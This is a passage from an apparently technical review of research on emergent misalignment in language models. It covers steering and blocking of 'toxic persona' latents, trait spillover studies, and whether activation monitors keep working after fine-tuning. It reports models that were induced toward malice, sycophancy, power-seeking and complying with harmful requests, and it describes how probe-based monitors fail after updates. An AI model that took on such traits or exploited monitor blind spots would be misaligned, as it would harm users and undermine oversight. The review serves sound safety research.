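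| Megalomaniacal Declarations (Gemma 2) | 35.9% | 27.5% → 0.4% | 16.7% → 0.4% | 18.8% → 0.8% |
| Prescriptive Gender Morality (Gemma 2) | 35.0% | 27.5% → 11.7% | 16.7% → 14.6% | 18.8% → 9.6% |

Some of the Gemma 2 results come from runs in which more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. Even so, a latent can clearly be good at suppressing misalignment without being good at producing it. The colonization latent, which responds to science fiction about AI, produced almost no misalignment but suppressed it about as well as the jailbreak latent did, and better in the legal variant.

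To learn what kind of text these latents reflect, the researchers ran a million web documents through the models and, for each of 23 latents, collected the 1,000 documents that activated it most. The documents came from an open corpus because the developers of the four models have not published their training data. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination or abuse, while others shared only a sarcastic tone. Fine-tuning a model on a latent's top documents raised that latent's activation in 21 of 23 cases.

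Yet the human-written documents did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after Llama 3.1 8B wrote a question to fit each one and GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the text. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a variant that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. The selected documents came from a pool of 50,000 that a language model had also scored for misaligned content. The random documents were not filtered this way, so the filter may explain part of the difference.

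These results are evidence against the simple explanation that raising the latent is enough to make a model malicious. They don't rule it out, because the latent may not have risen enough, and models trained on raw web pages often wrote more web text instead of answering the question.

### Does one latent link the behaviors?

Each part of the argument for entanglement has some support, but less than it first appears to have. The argument is that fine-tuning increases the activation of one latent, many bad behaviors then become more common, and reducing that activation makes them rare again.

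Wang and colleagues kept the latents that most increased misalignment on their 44 prompts, so part of the latent's effect on those prompts is due to how they chose it. Two later results make luck an unlikely explanation. In three of their models, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random latents from the same high-ranking pool, and the average misalignment rate was at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected latents on the same 44 prompts but measured misalignment on different ones, and their latents still controlled it. But a search for latents that cause broad misalignment will favor broad latents, so it can show that such a latent exists but not that fine-tuning works mainly through it.

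Reversal is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems, because many interventions reverse emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also reversed it by raising latents that fine-tuning had lowered. In Llama, adding a latent for statements about being an assistant reduced misalignment in the medical variant from 22.9% to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned variant on correct health advice for 35 steps, and its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, although latent #10 remained above its original level. Subtracting a villain direction could therefore suppress malicious answers even if something else caused them.

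Strong steering may also push activations outside their normal range. In their first pass, Wang and colleagues added a vector 0.4 times the usual length of an activation at every token. A vector of that length rotates the activation by about 22 degrees if the two are at right angles. The limit on incoherence keeps the text readable, but the model's internal state may still be one that fine-tuning wouldn't produce. In Gemma 3, steering caused far more misalignment than fine-tuning did, which suggests that it changed the activations more than fine-tuning does.

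Steering strength matters because the misalignment rate is far from proportional to it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, steered an unmodified Qwen 2.5 14B with directions for recklessness. As the strength increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while a random vector had no effect. A small shift along these directions would therefore do almost nothing, and a large one would account for everything that fine-tuning does. A fairer test would add the same amount of the direction that fine-tuning added, then compare the steered model with the fine-tuned variant.

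The behaviors do not all depend on latent #10. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less factual, whereas steering with the "sarcasm/satire" latent increased factual errors. Latent #10 also did not increase one form of deception, in which the model claims to have answers that would require tools it lacks. Variants trained on different datasets had different mixtures of bad behavior, and no single latent reproduced any of these mixtures. Wang and colleagues describe several misaligned personas, of which the toxic one is the most influential.

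A feature can be the main cause of several kinds of malicious answer and still link malice only weakly, or not at all, to sycophancy. Suppose the toxic persona latent is the only thing that connects the two traits across a set of variants, and its activation correlates at 0.8 with malice but 0.3 with sycophancy. If the relations are linear, the two traits will correlate at 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24.

A variant trained on bad medical advice could nevertheless score higher on sycophancy without flattering anyone. The most effective latent in Llama responds to propagandistic praise, and latents for sarcastic praise caused misalignment in both Qwen and Gemma 2. A sycophancy direction built from gushing answers might overlap with these latents. Selective steering of the kind that separated agreement from praise would help to detect this overlap.

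### What the dictionary can distort

The number of latents behind a behavior also depends on how the autoencoder divides up the activations, because it may split one concept across several latents. Suppose fine-tuning raises sarcasm by four units, and the autoencoder has separate latents for sarcastic advice, quotations, fiction and reviews that each rise by one. A latent for toxic characters that rises by two would rank above each of them, even though sarcasm rose twice as much in total.

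Something like this may have happened in GPT-4o. Six of the ten strongest latents relate directly or loosely to sarcasm. Four of them overlap more with each other than the rest do, though Wang and colleagues found that they were not equivalent. Steering with a combined sarcasm direction would show whether the toxic persona latent stands out because it matters more or because the dictionary did not split it into several latents.

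One latent can also stand in for several others. In the toy dictionary, let (1, 0) represent sycophancy, (0, 1) malice, and (0.6, 0.8) a flattering villain, a combination common in fiction. If fine-tuning moves a variant from (0, 0) to (3, 4), both traits increase, but only the villain latent changes, rising from 0 to 5. The sparsity rule keeps the sycophancy and malice latents at zero. Subtracting the villain latent returns the variant to (0, 0) and removes both traits.

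The two traits in this example could have changed for unrelated reasons, even though the whole argument for entanglement seems to hold. One latent rises, both traits increase, and suppressing the latent reverses both. Plain projection scores would have shown increases of 3 and 4. A variant that gained only sycophancy would reveal the difference, because at (3, 0) the sycophancy latent has the largest value (3, against 1.8 for the villain latent), so the villain latent stays at zero.

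This artifact is less likely to explain the OpenAI results as a whole. The fine-tuning data contained bad car advice but no bank robberies, so something in the model must have connected the bad advice to the broader behavior. Absorption could still affect how many latents appear to make that connection.

An autoencoder's training also starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations may split them into different latents. A latent that appears in only one dictionary would be a poor candidate for a mechanism in the model. Vetter and colleagues found latents for jailbreak personas and sarcasm in four models with different dictionaries, so the general theme is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Three of their four effective Llama latents also matched ones Arditi and Chen had reported earlier. But both projects used the same Llama dictionary, so this match doesn't show whether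 another training run would produce the same latents.

The last problem is that a dictionary trained before fine-tuning has no latents for anything that fine-tuning creates. We can write the fine-tuning shift d as

d = Δ₁w₁ + Δ₂w₂ + … + r

where Δᵢ is the change in the average activation of latent i, wᵢ is its direction, and r is the change in the average reconstruction error. New structure may end up in r, which a ranking of latents ignores. It may also raise an old latent that points in a similar direction, and researchers would then describe the new structure by the old latent's name. Reporting the length of r would show how much of the shift the latents miss, but it would not detect a mislabeled rise.

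Wang and colleagues expected the old dictionary to work because their fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer training may require crosscoders, which learn latents for both models together. Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked that their dictionary still reconstructed activations well during extended training. Good average reconstruction is reassuring, but it could hide a small new component that strongly affects behavior.

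Instead of using a dictionary, Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Differences in the answer's wording therefore could not affect the comparison. The main directions of difference in four domains overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. Directions for writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, so a high value alone does not show that a persona is involved. But the shared persona directions and the shared style directions overlapped by only 0.182. A shared persona structure can thus be found without a sparse autoencoder, at least in one model.

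### Removing directions during training

Steering a variant after fine-tuning tests whether a direction affects its answers, but not whether narrow training caused broad misalignment through that direction. To test that, researchers need to block the direction during training and see whether the model still becomes broadly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues list Casademunt and colleagues' proposal, concept ablation during fine-tuning, as a possible defense against emergent misalignment. Nadaf and the BLOCK-EM project ran tests of this general kind.

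Throughout training on bad advice, Nadaf subtracted the part of each activation at three layers that lay along his persona directions. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The persona directions partly overlapped with the direction of the default assistant, so he repeated the test after removing that overlap, and the rate was still 0.0%. When he removed the persona directions only after training, misalignment fell by 36%. The directions therefore seem to matter more for acquiring the behavior than for expressing it.

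However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, and its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. If the model never learned to give that advice, the experiment can't show how the behavior would have spread. Nadaf adds that the narrow score uses the same alignment ratings as the broad one, so anything that makes answers better in general will lower it. The drop may therefore overstate how much the model failed to learn. The random control also has a weakness, because random directions probably carry much less of the model's normal activity than persona directions do.

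BLOCK-EM comes closer to separating the lesson from its spread. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose 20 latents in Llama 3.1 8B that could both produce and suppress misalignment. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever one of these latents moved past its level in the original model in the harmful direction. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

λ × max(0, z_variant − z_original)²

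where λ sets the strength. The model can change freely in every other way. Averaged over six domains, a strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while the narrow bad advice became only about 4% less common in relative terms. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing random latents had little or no effect in some versions and a partial effect in others.

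The latents came from a variant trained only on bad financial advice, but blocking them also worked for the other domains. Training on different narrow tasks therefore seems to generalize through some of the same latents. This is better evidence for a shared cause than steering alone, because training determined how far the activations moved, and the model still learned the narrow task.

The behaviors may also spread in other ways. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, or passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the layers after the blocked one, so it did not depend on those layers learning to work around the block. Replacing the blocked layer's activations with those of the original model eliminated the misalignment, so the cause lay at that layer or earlier. A new search there found other latents that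 could steer misalignment, and blocking these along with the original set kept the rate lower.

The replacement latents may be more pieces of the same concept, which the first search missed because the dictionary had split it, or they may be a different mechanism that produces similar answers. Comparing the mixture of bad behaviors before and after the return could help distinguish these explanations, since latents for different personas tend to produce different mixtures. In either case, broad misalignment could occur without the original 20 latents, although they were the easiest route to it.

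The method of blocking also matters. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that constant subtraction pushed the activations below their usual level and that training compensated by pushing them back up. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Removing a direction and steering against it are different tests, and an increase in misalignment from steering would not show that the direction is irrelevant to how the behavior spreads.

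## Twenty-four fine-tuned models compared in behavior and in activations

The misalignment experiments measured what else changed after one kind of bad training. To find out which of many traits move together, researchers have to train for each trait in turn and score each resulting model on all of them. Hunter and colleagues did this for 24 traits. In an appendix, they also compared the activations of 24 fine-tuned models, and most of the groups of traits they had found in behavior did not appear in the activations.

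### From questions to trait scores

The traits include sycophancy, narcissism, cooperation, three ethical frameworks and a tendency to claim sentience. Each has 50 training questions, at least 100 test questions and a scoring rubric. The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They induced traits in four ways: a system prompt with instructions to show the trait, eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with the judge's score for the trait as the reward. The two prompting methods do not change the weights, so many of the "elicited models" are the original model with a different prompt.

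The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, first decided whether an answer contained any evidence about the trait and then scored it from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues converted each score to a logit, log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the score as a fraction, adjusted slightly to keep it away from 0 and 1. They averaged the logits over the test questions and divided by a standard deviation. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 95 to 100 counts about six times as much as a rise from 50 to 60. This makes changes easier to see in a model already near a limit, but it also magnifies any quirks in the judge's very high and very low scores.

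The wording of a question can itself link two traits. If a question about sharing credit invites answers that are both narcissistic and power-seeking, training on those answers will teach both traits. Hunter and colleagues therefore scored every example answer on the rubrics for all the other traits. They removed a question if its high and low answers also differed clearly on more than one unintended trait, then had a model rewrite the rejected questions and add new ones. Because this rule allows overlap with one other trait, it should work well against questions that measure general badness but less well against those that link one particular pair. The researchers acknowledge that their example answers never express a single trait cleanly.

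Changes in untargeted traits, which the researchers call spillover, were typically about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted trait. The researchers excluded 24 of 240 runs because the targeted trait had hardly changed. Fine-tuning for agreeableness and for caring about the user failed in both chat models, presumably because they already had these traits.

### Three groups of traits

Hunter and colleagues then looked for groups with exploratory factor analysis, which tries to explain the correlations among many scores with a few underlying variables, or factors. A trait's loading is roughly its correlation with a factor. They left out five traits that concern reasoning style, taste or safety behavior, and ran the analysis separately on the 73 to 89 elicited models made from each original model. Three factors emerged:

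| Factor | Traits, with loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, resource acquisition 0.51 |
| 2 | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, caring about animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, spitefulness −0.44, neuroticism −0.43 |
| 3 | Honesty and humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

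Sycophancy thus groups with narcissism and power-seeking. If the first factor were their only link, sycophancy would correlate with narcissism at 0.63 (the product of their loadings, 0.73 × 0.86) and with power-seeking at 0.59. Spitefulness, the trait closest to malice, loads weakly on a different factor. Because sycophancy has a single score here, the analysis can't show whether praise, agreement or both go with narcissism.

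The factors were much the same in all three models. Each model's version of a factor had a similarity of at least 0.92 with the other two models' versions, compared with 0.58 for the top 5% of shuffled data. But this result depends on pooling the four methods. Data from only the models fine-tuned toward high levels of a trait (14 to 18 per original model) supported one or two factors. Most of the evidence for three groups therefore comes from prompting and reinforcement learning, but the comparison with activations used only fine-tuned models.

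### Change that occurs whatever the trait

The researchers measured shared drift in two ways. They trained three copies of each model on data built like the trait sets but meant to elicit "nothing in particular". They also averaged the spillover onto each trait from all the runs that targeted a different one. For Qwen3.5-9B, the largest changes were:

| Trait | Average spillover | Neutral training |
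|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Across all traits and models, the two measures correlated at 0.46.

The average's forecasts correlated with the measured spillover from fine-tuning at 0.58, even though they predict nearly the same change in a trait whatever the model was trained on. Forecasts based on neutral training correlated at 0.34, about as well as Claude's best. The most accurate method, copying the results of the same training on the other two models, reached 0.71. Drift probably explains part of that correlation too, because models that drift alike will have similar results even where the targeted trait makes no difference.

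The average spillover likely overstates how much change is independent of the trait. The 24 traits include narcissism, power-seeking, resource acquisition and claims of superintelligence, so anything these four have in common raises the average and counts as drift. A list with more gentle traits would give a different average. Neutral training avoids this problem but may understate the drift, since bland examples could change a model less than examples with a strong character.

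In Qwen3.5-9B, drift mostly moved the model back toward its base version. The average spillover onto each trait correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat models on that trait. Some of this could be a general pull toward the middle of the scale, but the correlation was still 0.72 after controlling for the starting level. For neutral training it was 0.43. Fine-tuning on fifty examples of almost anything seems to undo part of what post-training taught. If post-training made a model both kinder to users and more reluctant to claim sentience, variants that lose more of that training will change more on both traits, even if the traits have no other connection.

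The model that wrote the training answers can also cause drift. In an experiment with an earlier version of the data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers from three other models, and its trait scores moved toward those of the model that wrote the answers. The match was closest when Qwen3-8B had written the answers (a correlation of 0.90) and weaker with GPT-4.1 mini (0.71). With Nemotron, the correlation of 0.38 was no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers in the main study, so all the fine-tuned variants may have picked up some of its character.

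Before the factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average change, which removes drift that is the same in every run. As the earlier algebra showed, drift that varies in size between runs can still correlate the scores. Its size probably did vary, since runs that changed their own trait more also changed the other traits more (a correlation of 0.45).

### Fine-tuning shifts in one model

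The activation experiment used 24 fine-tuned variants of Qwen3-8B-Base. The researchers measured each variant's fine-tuning shift, the mean change in its activations at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts. The cosines between all 276 pairs of shifts were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. The shared axis made up 52% of each shift's norm on average, and the results were consistent at layers 18 and 27.

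This model was already a base model, so the shared axis can't be a return to base-model behavior. It might represent learning to answer questions like an assistant, or the style of whichever model wrote the examples. Training the same model on neutral data would help identify the axis, but the study's neutral runs used other models.

Traits can be opposed even if their shifts have positive cosines, because a large shared component can outweigh the opposition in the rest. Suppose every shift has length 1 and a component of 0.52 along the shared axis. The shared component then adds 0.52², or 0.27, to each cosine, and the remainders have a squared length of 0.73. Two shifts with exactly opposite remainders would have a cosine of 0.27 − 0.73, or −0.46. The lowest cosine was 0.09, so the cosine between those two remainders would be (0.09 − 0.27) / 0.73, or −0.25. On these average figures, no two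 traits were close to opposite. The conclusion reverses if 52% is a share of the squared length, as some papers report it. Exact opposites would then have a cosine of 0.04, and the remainders of the pair at 0.09 would have a cosine of −0.90.

Hunter and colleagues removed the shared axis to test directly for opposition. They then compared pairs of traits at opposite ends of their behavioral factors, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, with random pairs. The supposed opposites were no more opposed than the random pairs (p = 0.68). Only one of the six behavioral factors, empathy, also appeared as a dimension of the activations more clearly than expected by chance. Grouping the shifts by similarity gave five clusters that only partly matched the behavioral factors.

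These six factors came from an earlier version of the study, which used a different model and a partly different list of traits, so the experiment did not test the three factors above. Some of the oppositions may not have been real. One was between honesty and humility on one side and utilitarian ethics on the other, and another was between self-preservation and effort. In the later, larger analysis, utilitarian ethics and self-preservation loaded only weakly on every factor (their strongest loadings were −0.29 and −0.07), and effort was no longer on the list. If the earlier factors were partly noise, there is no reason to expect the activations to reproduce them.

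The behavioral and activation measurements seem to agree in at least one case. In the earlier version, the activation shift for "harm-refusal" was closer to the shifts for cooperation and honesty than to the one for punitiveness, which that version called harm elaboration. In the main study, a high harm-refusal score means, despite its name, that the model complies with harmful requests, and cooperation training raised that score by 0.84. If the earlier version scored the trait the same way, the surprising link between cooperation and compliance with harmful requests appears in both behavior and activations.

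### What factors and cosines compare

The behavioral results form a grid with a row for each trained variant and a column for each measured trait. Factor analysis compares columns, and it groups sycophancy with narcissism because their scores rise and fall together across all the variants, most of which targeted neither trait. The cosine between the fine-tuning shifts for sycophancy and narcissism compares two rows, since it measures how similarly training for each trait changed the model.

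Spillover from fine-tuning was far from symmetric. Training for one trait could affect a second much more than training for the second affected the first. The rows and columns of the behavioral grid can therefore give different groups, and two traits can belong to one factor even if training for them moves the model in different directions. A fairer comparison would correlate the rows, which hold each variant's scores on all 24 traits, and check whether variants with similar scores have similar activation shifts. This would require no new training.

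The shifts also differ from trait directions. A persona vector like those of Lu and colleagues is a contrast between positive and negative answers, so whatever the answers share cancels out. A fine-tuning shift lacks that contrast, so it includes everything that training changed: the trait, the drift, the writer's style and the chance effects of one training run. To measure sycophancy in the 24 variants from activations, a laboratory would project each variant's shift onto a separate sycophancy direction. Hunter and colleagues did not do this in the appendix, so no one yet knows whether trait scores from activations would form the same groups as the judged scores.

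The variants trained toward low levels of a trait could supply such directions. If training for high honesty produces drift plus an honesty component, and training for low honesty produces the same drift minus that component, half the difference between the two shifts is the honesty component alone. The main study has fine-tuned variants of both kinds for seven traits. These pairs would also provide a badly needed check on the method. If even they do not look opposed after the shared axis is removed, the comparison can't detect opposition.

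### Could the judge have created the groups?

The judge may have created the behavioral groups, which would explain why they are missing from the activations. Sycophancy, narcissism, risk affinity and claims of superintelligence are all easily expressed in an effusive, overconfident manner, and a judge that reacts to this manner would raise all four scores. Agreement with the second judge was high overall but ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 for individual traits. The researchers compared the judge with human raters only in spot checks.

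In the reinforcement learning runs, the judge also supplied the reward, so a model could learn to exploit overlap between two rubrics. Such overlap is symmetric, and reinforcement learning produced much more symmetric spillover than fine-tuning (0.56 compared with 0.18). But a real link between traits could also be symmetric, so this result is only a reason to suspect that rubric overlap contributed.

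The results do not fit well with a general halo effect, in which the judge scores every trait from an overall impression of the model as nice or nasty. Human trait correlations predicted the spillover from fine-tuning only moderately (0.32), with some large exceptions. Cooperation training lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each and raised punitiveness by 0.62. Training for narcissism, power-seeking or resource acquisition barely changed spitefulness, with shifts between −0.17 and +0.12. A general halo effect would have produced neither result. Tone may still have affected some of the judge's scores. Training for certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2, which could mean that the model became less accommodating or that the judge reads blunt answers as disagreeable.

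Chance is a smaller problem for the behavioral factors than for the activation shifts. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, but the factors recurred in three models. The activation experiment used one model and one run per trait, so an unusual run could have distorted a shift without anyone noticing.

### Prompts that evoke no trait

The neutral prompts may have missed the traits. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some support. It compared several models with variants fine-tuned on the word game Taboo, and prompts from the game changed the activations roughly three to five times as much as neutral prompts did.

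Cosines don't depend on length, so a smaller shift would weaken the measured opposition between traits only if the trait component shrank more than the rest. Suppose that component has length 4 on prompts that evoke the trait and length 1 on neutral ones, and each training set also adds an unrelated component of length 3, in its own direction, on every prompt. After the shared axis is removed, two directly opposed traits have a cosine of −16/25, or −0.64, on the relevant prompts but only −1/10 on the neutral ones, which would be easy to miss among 24 noisy shifts.

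Fine-tuning also appears to change a model in much the same way on every prompt. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) adapted 18 models to 26 tasks and behaviors and compared the change in activations across inputs. For the nine behaviors, which included answering in a given language or persona, the change on each input had an average cosine of 0.84 with the mean change, which accounted for 71% of the changes' squared length. An adapter with random weights also reached a cosine of 0.66, probably because activations on different inputs have so much in common that almost any change to the weights affects them similarly.

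In that study, "shared" means shared between inputs, not between traits. The inputs also came from the behavior the model had learned, so the result does not show that a request for a soup recipe would produce the same change as a request for flattery. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) addresses that question more closely. It suggests that without sufficiently diverse examples, models fail to learn when not to generalize, and so shift in broadly shared directions that the training responses determine. The sets of 50 answers lack this diversity, because every answer in a set expresses the same trait. Neutral prompts might therefore reveal more of the trait than expected, and the simplest way to find out is to repeat the measurement on the existing test questions.

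### What one average leaves out

A single average at one layer could also be too coarse. If fine-tuning makes a model flatter users who show it their work and criticize users who ask for criticism, the two changes may partly cancel in the mean. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with those of the original model throughout training on four tasks, but that SAE latents, a finer measurement, diverged much further. On a set of math problems, the latents' similarity to the original at one layer fell from 0.793 after 400 steps to 0.708 after 2,000.

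The contrast is smaller than it looks. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length, and a fine-tuning shift measures this difference. SAE latents may also exaggerate change, because a small change in the activations can switch a latent on or off. Still, latents would show which features changed on which prompts, while the mean shift combines them all.

Gröger and colleagues provide the best evidence that averages preserve an adapter's effect on behavior. They replaced everything an adapter added with its average, so that every input received the same vector at a given point in the network. This kept 88% of the adapter's effect on the traits they tested, while keeping everything except the average preserved only 33%. But they used a separate vector for every weight matrix the adapter changed, so a trait that one layer's average misses could be present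 in another's. Their traits were also ones a model should show in every answer, such as replying in a particular language, whereas sycophancy depends on what the user has said.

### Links outside the reach of a cosine

Even if the mean shifts contain all the information about a trait, their cosines might not show the link. Later layers can turn different shifts into the same behavior, as happened with factual and opinion sycophancy in Llama. Behavior may also depend on the size of a shift, so two variants with nearly parallel shifts could behave differently because only one shift is large enough to change the answers.

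Steering would test this more directly than another geometric analysis. A laboratory could add each of the 24 mean shifts to the original model's activations and score the result on all 24 traits. If the steered models reproduced the spillover seen in the fine-tuned ones, the shifts would contain the links between traits even though the cosines do not show them. If they reproduced only the drift, the shifts would lack the information that distinguishes training on one trait from training on another. Missing trait information seems the most likely explanation for the mismatch, because both the neutral prompts and the single average could have removed it.

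### Ten adapters for the Big Five

Results differ when training contrasts high and low levels of a trait. *Persona Cartography* (2026) used low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that researchers can scale or combine. Ten adapters cover the Big Five, one to raise and one to lower each trait. Across six models from three families, each adapter changed its target trait more as its scale increased, and combined adapters had roughly additive effects.

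The adapters learned from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, both written by a teacher model. For the agreeableness adapter, the preferred answer is agreeable and the rejected one is disagreeable, so the model learns little from anything they share, including the teacher's general style. The weights of each adapter that raises a trait had a negative cosine with the weights of the adapter that lowers it. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned only on high-trait answers, which teaches the style along with the trait, and this may be one reason all their cosines were positive.

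*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished working draft, provides evidence for this from 134 adapters trained on one small model. After training on contrasting pairs, adapters for opposite traits had an average cosine of −0.08, compared with 0.24 for similar traits. A later stage trained each adapter to imitate the model's own in-character writing, and adapters for opposite traits from that stage had a cosine of +0.12. All the adapters from that stage also shared one direction, which accounted for 15% of their squared length and made the model talk about itself in the first person. These cosines compare weights and need not match cosines between activations, but the pattern resembles the shared axis that Hunter and colleagues found.

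Contrasting pairs do not remove side effects from behavior. *Persona Cartography* also includes a control adapter, trained with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. It increased how often Llama 3.1 8B apologized for correct answers by almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. Without the control, the agreeableness adapter's whole increase would have looked like a link between agreeableness and sycophancy. The teacher can also create links. If it tends to write agreeable characters as conscientious, the preferred answers will show both traits.

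The two projects also found different groups of traits. *Persona Cartography* recovered four factors from a model's conversations, which it calls tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution, and none of them closely matches the three from Hunter and colleagues. *Persona Cartography* describes how a single model varies between conversations, while Hunter and colleagues describe how a model changes when researchers induce different traits, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Only the second kind of variation bears on which traits fine-tuning will change together.

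## Whether the trait directions themselves move during fine-tuning

Projecting the fine-tuning shifts of the 24 trait models onto a sycophancy direction would give each variant a sycophancy score. But the direction would come from the original model, and training that changes a model's traits may also change how the model represents them. If the laboratory extracted the direction again from each variant, it would be scoring each one along its own direction, and the scores would not be directly comparable.

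### Fixed and re-extracted directions

Let h and h′ be the mean activations of the original model and the variant on the same prompts, and let v and v′ be the trait directions extracted from each, both scaled to length 1. With the fixed direction v, the change in the trait score is v · (h′ − h), the projection of the fine-tuning shift. If each model gets its own direction, the change is

v′ · h′ − v · h = v · (h′ − h) + (v′ − v) · h′

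The last term comes entirely from the change in direction. It can easily be larger than the first term because it depends on the whole activation and not just the shift. Suppose activations have length 100, and the shift has length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with v. The first term is then 3, but rotating the direction by only 5 degrees, which noise in the extraction could cause, can add or subtract almost 9.

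A laboratory can avoid this problem by scoring each model against its own extremes. It would measure how far the model's default activation lies along the line from its mean under prompts for kindness (0) to its mean under prompts for malice (1). In this toy example, the original malice direction is (1, 0):

| Model | Malicious mean | Kind mean | Default mean | Fixed score | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
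| Original | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Variant where everything shifts | (6, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.25 |
| Variant where only the default shifts | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.75 |
| Variant with a new malice axis | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | 0.75 |

The fixed score falls in the last variant even though its default behavior has moved most of the way to malice. The relative position has a different problem. If all the activations shift equally along an axis that still controls malice, the variant becomes more malicious under every prompt, but its relative position stays at 0.25. The fixed score would rise in that case, but it would rise just as much if the shift were only a new style of answering that overlaps with the malice direction.

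Re-extraction also depends on how well the variant follows the prompts. A variant trained to be malicious may stay malicious when a prompt asks for kindness, which shortens the distance between the two mean activations. The original model may refuse to write malicious answers that the variant writes freely, so the two directions would come from different texts. Running one stored set of answers through both models would keep the texts the same, though the variant would never write some of those answers.

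### How often fixed probes fail

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then applied the same directions, unchanged, to updated versions of the models. The probes detected four properties of a prompt, such as whether it was harmful or contained personal information.

After fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, the probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the combinations of model, probe, layer and update. The figure was 54% for adapters trained on a quantized model, which stores its weights with less precision. Quantization alone caused such a drop in only 1.9% of cases.

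Some probes degraded much more often than others. Across all the updates, the probe for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for a probe that separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The second probe's stability may not extend to other models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used the same test set with Qwen 2.5 3B and found that standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after fine-tuning on refusals.

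Duan retrained probes on the fine-tuned models in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The models usually still represented the property, but the old direction no longer detected it well.

These failure rates don't count uniform shifts in a probe's scores, the error that matters most for comparing variants. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks texts within one model, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. A probe could keep a perfect AUROC while giving every text a higher score in the variant, and a laboratory that compares averages would mistake this shift for a change in the trait.

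Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through both models and fits a map from the variant's activations back to the original's, so that the old probe can read them. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, or brought it above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair. The method suits properties of a prompt, which stay the same whichever model processes it. But a trait is a property of the model, so mapping the variant's activations onto the original's would tend to remove the change the laboratory wants to measure.

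### Persona vectors across training stages

Persona vectors can remain usable through much longer training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Vectors from as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining could still steer the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

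Steering can work with a poorer match between the old and later trait directions than measurement can. If their cosine is 0.3, adding 10 units of the old vector moves the model 3 units along the later direction, which may be enough to bring out the trait. As a measure, the old vector registers only 0.3 of each unit of change along the later direction, and it can pick up unrelated changes because 91% of its squared length points elsewhere. Successful steering therefore shows that the two directions are related, but not that the old one still gives accurate scores.

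The content of a persona can also change. Sadism became more common early in pretraining among the evil answers that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used to build the vectors. The vectors for evil and impoliteness followed parallel paths, which the researchers take as a sign that the two may be intertwined. But both sets of prompts ask for hostile text, so a change in how the model represents hostility would move both vectors.

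The same vector can also have different effects in different models. The evil and sycophancy vectors steered OLMo-3 less strongly after post-training on preferred and rejected answers. Two variants with the same projection score may therefore behave differently. In Apertus 8B, evil vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version, although early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked.

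Fine-tuning is far shorter than pretraining, so it should usually move the directions less. But it can also target the trait a direction is supposed to measure, and the results from pretraining provide little evidence about that case.

### Seven fixed directions during fine-tuning

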